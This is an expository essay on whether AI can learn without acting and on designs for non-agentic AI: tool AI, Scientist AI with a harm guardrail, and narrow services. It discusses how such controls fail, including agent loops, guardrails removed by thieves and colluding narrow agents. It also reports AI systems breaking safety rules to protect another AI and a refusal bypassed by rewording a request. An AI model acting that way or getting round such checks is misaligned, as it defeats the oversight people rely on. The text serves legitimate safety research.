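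Extinction would apply to an AI system only if the system kept learning. A program that is no longer being trained will answer questions equally well after a year without use. For such a program, the harder problem is how it could have become intelligent.

### Whether intelligence can develop without movement

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped, well-lit drum, attached to opposite ends of a pivoting bar. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small basket. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw through its own steps.

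Unlike the kittens in the baskets, the kittens that walked soon learned to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, to blink at an approaching object and to avoid what looked like a steep drop. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to connect its own movements with the resulting changes in what it sees before it can use sight to guide its body.

Other explanations are possible. A kitten that has no effect on its surroundings may stop paying attention to them. Richard Walk and colleagues tested this in the 1980s by giving passive kittens something interesting to watch, and found that they could learn to avoid the drop without walking around. The tests also required movement, so a kitten might have seen the surface well but not known how to place its paw. And the basket kittens behaved normally after about two days of free movement in the light, which suggests they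 lacked practice rather than a basic understanding of space.

The kitten experiment therefore counts against the idea that a creature can learn to steer a body without having steered one. That is a real limitation for a robot, but a boxed system that types answers doesn't need to control a body. The experiment provides very little evidence about whether a creature could learn mathematics or history without moving.

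Children who have been able to move very little since infancy are better evidence for that. Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Without treatment, children with type I never sit up unaided, while children with type II can sit but never walk. Arnold von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and teenagers with various types of the disease, 45 of their healthy siblings, and 59 other healthy children. All three groups had average scores in the normal range, and the group with the disease scored no lower than the others. The older children with the disease did particularly well on verbal tests, and von Gontard and colleagues speculated that they had put their effort into knowledge because the disease kept them from other activities.

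James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer (2002) hid objects from toddlers with type II spinal muscular atrophy who had never walked, and found that these children searched for the objects about as well as healthy children. Crawling and walking may help children learn about space, but children seem able to learn about it in other ways too.

The results for type I, the most severe form, are less encouraging. Graziela Polido and colleagues (2017) used eye-tracking to test a small group of children with type I, and found that they made more mistakes than healthy children when matching pictures and other items. The study can't separate the possible causes, which include the children's lack of movement, years on a ventilator, fewer chances to talk and play, and effects of the disease on the brain.

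All these children could act. Even those with type I usually move their eyes and faces, and many of the others can talk, hold a toy or ask an adult to fetch one. A child who asks what is behind the sofa and gets an adult to look has run a small experiment without walking. The studies are good evidence that intelligence can develop without walking or much handling of objects, but they don't show that it can develop without any influence over what one sees and hears next. Nobody has tested a child with no output from birth, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the child would have to respond in some way.

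### Learning from recorded actions

Language models come closer to that extreme. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that people have already written. Its predictions don't affect which text comes next. The model still learns useful things about the world, so such learning doesn't always require acting.

There is a well-known reason to expect a passive learner to struggle with cause and effect. Suppose that a hospital has treated 500 mildly ill patients and 500 severely ill ones. Its doctors gave a drug to 400 of the mild patients but only 100 of the severe ones. The drug does nothing at all. Whether or not they took it, 90% of the mild patients recovered and 30% of the severe ones. If the records don't mention how ill anyone was, they show

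P(recovery | drug) = (360 + 30) / 500 = 78%,

P(recovery | no drug) = (90 + 120) / 500 = 42%.

Giving the drug to everybody would leave the recovery rate at 60%, the same as giving it to nobody, even though the drug looks very effective. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of recovery when someone intervenes and gives the drug as P(recovery | do(drug)), which is 60% here. A drug that did raise recovery from 42% to 78% could produce the same records. No system, however intelligent, could tell the two cases apart from those records alone, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

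However, a learner can learn from an experiment without carrying it out. If the doctors had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and had recorded that they did, anyone who read the records could see that the drug had no effect. Records of how ill each patient was would also help, as long as no other hidden difference mattered. The data must contain the right information, but it doesn't matter who collected it. Human writing is full of trials, repairs, recipes and arguments about what caused what, so a model that learns from it has access to the results of many people's actions.

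In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could also learn to experiment just by watching an expert. They recorded the expert acting in small artificial worlds where some variables affected others. In each recording, the expert first changed the variables one at a time to find out what they did, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate these recordings, then let it act in new worlds with causal links that the recordings had not included. The network tested the variables, discovered the new links and used them to reach its goal. In further tests, a language model did something similar after seeing a few examples with explanations.

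The network had learned a general method without ever using it, a clear case of learning separated from acting. But it had to act in a new world, because the recordings didn't show which links that world contained. A boxed system in the same position would know which experiment to run but would have to ask somebody to run it.

Imitation can also go wrong when the expert knows something that the recordings leave out, a problem that Pedro Ortega and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose that a prize is in one of two boxes, and that the recorded experts always know which and open that one, so every opened box in the recordings contains the prize. A system that imitates them without their knowledge has to pick a box at random, but after picking the left one, it may become sure that the prize is there. It would then be treating its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an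 expert had made it. The system could correct this by opening boxes and seeing what was inside, or by learning from recordings of people who didn't know where the prize was and had to look.

Since 2023, developers have increasingly followed pretraining with training by trial and error. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for each correct answer. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model acted only in the limited sense of writing out attempts and having each one marked, but this evidently helped a great deal.

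It is less clear whether the practice taught the model anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when each model could make hundreds of attempts, the original versions solved at least as many problems. This suggests that passive learning had already supplied most of the ability, and that practice made the models use it reliably. Other researchers report that longer training produces solutions the original model couldn't find, so the question remains open.

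Either way, all the practice took place inside the developers' computers. A program can check a sum or a formal proof without information from outside, so a mathematical system could get as much practice as it needed in a sealed box. A system learning how a new drug affects the liver would need results from an experiment that someone outside had already done or was willing to do.

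## Proposals for systems that think but do not act

The oracle designs described earlier start with a system that may have goals, then restrict what it can say or what it gains by saying it. Some researchers would rather build a system with no goals, or one that makes plans but contains no instructions for carrying them out.

### Tool AI

The idea of tool AI grew out of a conversation between Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. They edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used the idea to criticise Yudkowsky's institute for assuming that any very capable AI system would be an agent.

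His main example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps is not designed to make drivers follow its advice, so nothing in its design favors making a bad route look good.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the instructions for acting.

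Karnofsky's tool differs from an oracle that has goals and is confined against its will, because the tool isn't trying to do anything. It may misunderstand a question and rank a terrible option first, but users shouldn't expect it to deceive them on purpose.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both steps involve hidden difficulties. A planner cannot examine every possible plan, even when it can predict exactly what each move does. For example, researchers needed about thirty years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take 20 moves and to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A program that planned better than people on harder problems would have to do far more than score routes, including original research and writing new programs for itself.

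Displaying the result is also difficult. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions, and a useful explanation has to omit nearly all of them. A program that selects what to omit by predicting what the user will believe is choosing words for their effect on the user. One reader of the exchange imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A program scored on the accuracy of its report might answer that the patient is certain to die soon. If the patient despaired and died as a result, the report would be accurate and the treatment would have cost nothing.

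Karnofsky replied with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. His version would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means.

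Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's plans are only strings of output signals, and that nobody knows what the parts of its models represent. Answering questions about a plan's effects is no easier, because every plan has far too many to list. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, a program that lacks the information that people value music may not include this in its answer.

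Karnofsky pointed out that the inside of Google Maps is unreadable too, yet its display shows drivers what they need. Its programmers achieved this through testing, without first proving that the program was safe. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was much too simple to be a guide. Both were partly right. Developers have improved language models mainly by testing them, as Karnofsky expected, but still find it hard to read the reasons for a model's answers. Testing also works best when mistakes do little harm. A bad route may delay a driver by only ten minutes, but a government can't try out a thousand plans for reforming its banks.

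### Whether tools turn into agents

Tallinn had asked whether a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple loop that queries the tool for the best action and then executes it. Karnofsky thought this was probably possible. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will have strong reasons to add the loop, because agents are more useful and more intelligent than tools.

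The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a person's checks take up a fraction h of the total time, a faster program can speed up the whole process by at most

1 / h.

If the program takes an hour to plan and a person takes an hour to check, h is one half. Making the program a thousand times faster reduces the total from two hours to just over one. Removing the person as well reduces it to under four seconds.

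The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members, some of whom clicked on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has clear rules and a clear winner, though, so human judgement is unusually easy to do without.

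Karnofsky considered that developers might race to build agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. His argument may be right, but it doesn't make the race less likely.

For a few years the evidence favoured Karnofsky. The language models of the early 2020s were more general than any earlier software, yet they mostly answered questions. Developers have since given leading models tools and network access, and now judge them partly by how much work they can complete alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in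 2025. These figures predate a correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as high as METR's tests can reliably measure.

These results support Gwern's first argument. A system that can do two days' work unattended is much less useful if somebody has to approve every step. But under the same measure the system may fail half of the time, so people still have good reason to check its work when a failure would do serious damage.

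Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and that it does better whenever other actions help. The essay adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. The proof concerns only what an agent could do, so it doesn't imply that an agent would refrain from acting when people wanted it to.

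The more interesting claim is that a system learns faster if it chooses its own data. Suppose the lightest load that snaps a type of cable is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 1,024, and each test puts one load on a new piece. A program that must choose all its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding that load. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range each time and needs ten.

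However, a tool can get the same benefit by displaying "512 kilograms" and waiting for an engineer to hang the weight. Karnofsky made this point when critics said that a tool would have to act to collect data. The tool still needs only ten tests, but an engineer has to visit the workshop for each one. The advantage of acting in this example is speed, which was already the first argument, and speed becomes decisive when a problem takes a million experiments.

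Gwern also counts many choices inside the computer as actions, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate and which examples to train on. A system that makes these choices well learns more and solves more problems. The mathematical training described earlier is good evidence of this, but it required no outside action. METR's results don't show whether acting on the outside world makes a system better at thinking, because METR lets the models run programs and see the results, and doesn't compare them with the same models without tools.

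### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more detailed technical design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their system, Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world. The paper argues that an agent needs intelligence, means of acting and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to stating probabilities, and have no goals.

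The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. If D is the data, T a theory, X a question with its context and Y a possible answer, the ideal output is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T.

For example, fish are dying in a river, and the cause is either waste from a factory or unusually warm water. Both theories seem equally likely at first. Then someone reports that fish are also dying upstream of the factory, which has a probability of 10% if waste is the cause and 40% if warm water is. The theories now have probabilities of 20% and 80%. If closing the factory would stop the deaths with probability 90% under the first theory and 5% under the second, the answer to whether closing it would work is

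0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%.

A system that kept only the most probable theory would have answered 5%. To avoid this kind of overconfidence, the world model would generate theories in proportion to their probability, possibly using a generative flow network. In this example, it would propose factory waste about one time in five. Real questions involve too many theories to add up, so the inference machine would be a neural network trained to estimate the total.

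Several features of Scientist AI are meant to keep it from having goals. Given the data and the starting probabilities, each question has a single correct answer, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It carries no memory from one question to the next. It also treats what people write as evidence about the world. A language model trained on the sentence "I am afraid of dying" learns to produce similar sentences, whereas Scientist AI would record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date and then infer whether that person was afraid.

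A real neural network only approximates the correct answers, and its errors might contain hidden goals. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has worked on this problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the consequences of a released prediction cannot affect how the system learns. The oracle that exaggerated a restaurant's chances did so because its announcement affected its score. Consequence-invariant training would not use such a score. The counterfactual oracle also removes this reward, but Bengio and colleagues aim to prevent preferences from forming at all, rather than confine a system that may already have them.

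The proposal adds a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate p, the probability of harm, with and without releasing an answer. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), in the two cases. If releasing the answer would raise p from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a limit that people have set.

Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would be dangerous behind this guardrail. They reason that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training rewards them. If a disaster required ten underestimates, each with an independent chance of 1%, all ten would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But one mistaken belief about a chemical could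 produce all ten errors, so the risk depends heavily on how independent the errors are.

The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes. It also measures danger by what the data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, so a predictor that recommends a poisonous chemical can still count as safe if nothing in the data suggests the chemical is poisonous. The paper lists what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete procedure for it. The theorem is therefore a reason to build and test the design, but not yet evidence that a working system would be safe.

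### Objections to a predictor without goals

A predictor's answers affect events even if it has no goal of doing so. Bengio and colleagues reply that forecasting the effects of an answer differs from choosing the answer for those effects. That distinction addresses the predictor's goals, but it doesn't settle which forecast to announce when a bank's survival depends on the forecast, as in the earlier example. Users could ask narrower questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if nobody publishes a forecast, or if users publish a figure of 10%. Each of these questions has one correct answer. Someone must still choose which figure to publish, but that choice would be visible.

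Another objection is that an accurate predictor has to model agents. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a system able to veto harmful actions would need to forecast human society as well as physics. To predict whether a fraud will succeed, for example, it would have to represent the fraudster's plans. Gwern took this kind of danger more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI system.

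Bengio and colleagues answer that their predictor would treat goals as facts about other people, without adopting them. It would give the probability that a fraudster sends a certain email, whereas a language model might write the email. This is a real difference, but a patient user could still extract the email piece by piece, as from a yes/no oracle. The system would contain the knowledge needed to commit the fraud whether or not it had goals of its own.

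Users could also build an agent around the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next query, which is essentially Tallinn's loop. The paper also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail against such agents, and says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Before an agent installs a software patch, for instance, the predictor could estimate what might go wrong.

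A guardrail protects people only if whoever runs the agent leaves it on. Someone who stole the predictor would probably remove the guardrail. The paper says that technical measures cannot solve this problem alone, and calls for laws and international treaties. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees cover dangers that arise inside the predictor and do not prevent people from misusing it.

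### Users with opposing aims

Misuse would be less of a problem if an AI system could give advice that helped only people with good intentions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. It gave a list when the question came from someone who expected such treatment and wanted to prepare, but a bully could get the same list by asking that question.

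To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid this, they modelled a defender and an attacker playing a single game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players know the rules but have limited computing power. An AI system with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read.

For example, a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night, and a thief chooses one to rob. The goods are worth £3 million in warehouse A and £1 million in warehouse B, and the thief gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard protects A with probability p, her average loss is 3(1 − p) million when he robs A and p million when he robs B. Her best choice makes these equal, so p = 3/4. If the thief robs A with probability q, his best choice makes the guard lose equally whichever warehouse she protects:

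1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

Anyone can solve this small game, but finding the best strategies in a very large one may take too long. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost all games of this type, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's much easier to find, because it reduces the problem to a set of linear equations. It follows that three conditions cannot all hold if the attacker can solve such equations and can compute anything the defender can:

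- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
- Both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it, so the defender has no secret key.

If the attacker cannot always find his best strategy without help, any two of these conditions can hold at the same time. The system could advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing. Whether such hard games exist depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computation.

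The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. A guard who protects warehouse A three nights in four loses £750,000 a night on average, whichever warehouse the thief chooses. The thief can't make her worse off by learning his own best strategy, which only stops him making mistakes that would have helped a guard who wasn't following the advice. The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can compute, not by how much anyone loses.

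The paper also considers players who lack facts rather than computing power. In one game, treasure is in one of two places and two players each search one, splitting it if they both find it. A player who alone knows the place gets three quarters on average, but if both know, each gets half, the same as without advice. Selective advice sometimes does better. In another game with four equally likely situations, the defender's choice settles the outcome in two and the attacker's choice settles it in the others. If the system reveals the situation only in the first two, the defender's average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

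Well-meant advice can hurt the defender in games where the players' interests partly overlap. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the system can publicly prove which. If the system proves strength whenever the defender is strong, the attacker will infer weakness from silence and launch a major attack. In the paper's example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A promise never to reveal anything would prevent this only if the attacker believed it.

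These results apply to users who are direct opponents, but most people asking for advice are not. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users, asking them questions that an attacker would struggle to answer, or giving less exact advice. The first two measures drop the assumption that the system cannot tell users apart. Because Scientist AI is a predictor without preferences, its guardrail or its operators would have to favour the defender.

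### Dividing the work among narrow services

Another way to limit what a system can do is to give it only one kind of job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticises the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Together they could do everything a general system can, including developing new services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a future Google Translate that might translate better than any person but would still do nothing else.

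A town that wanted a bridge could use one service to design it, another to predict floods and a third to check the design for faults. None would need information about the whole project or need to keep running after finishing its task. Separate services are easier to supervise than one system that does everything, provided that the service checking the design doesn't make the same errors as the one that produced it.

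However, a collection of services can act as an agent even if none of its parts is one. A company might connect a planning service to services that write emails and send payments. By Gwern's first argument, the company would also be tempted to replace the people who coordinate these services with another program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sees some promise in narrow systems that lack expertise in persuasion and hacking, but warns that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude.

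AI has also developed differently from what Drexler described. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. A company can still give separate copies different tasks and permissions, which preserves part of his proposal, but the copies have the same knowledge and flaws.

Tool AI separates planning from execution, so it depends on people continuing to decide which plans to carry out. Scientist AI separates knowledge from goals, which depends on whether its training leaves goals out. Drexler's proposal divides tasks among separate services, but whoever connects the services can undo that separation without changing any of them.
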